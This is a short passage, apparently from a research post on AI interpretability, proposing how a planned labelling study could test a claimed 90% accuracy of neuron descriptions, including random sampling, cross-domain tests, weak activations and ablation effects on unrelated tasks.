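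A labelling study could test the 90% figure more directly, and inneratom-ai plans one. The study would be most informative if neurons were chosen at random, their descriptions were written from one kind of text and tested on very different kinds, and the tests included weak activations. It should also measure how silencing each neuron affects tasks unrelated to its description. If performance on those tasks drops, the neuron has a use that the description missed.
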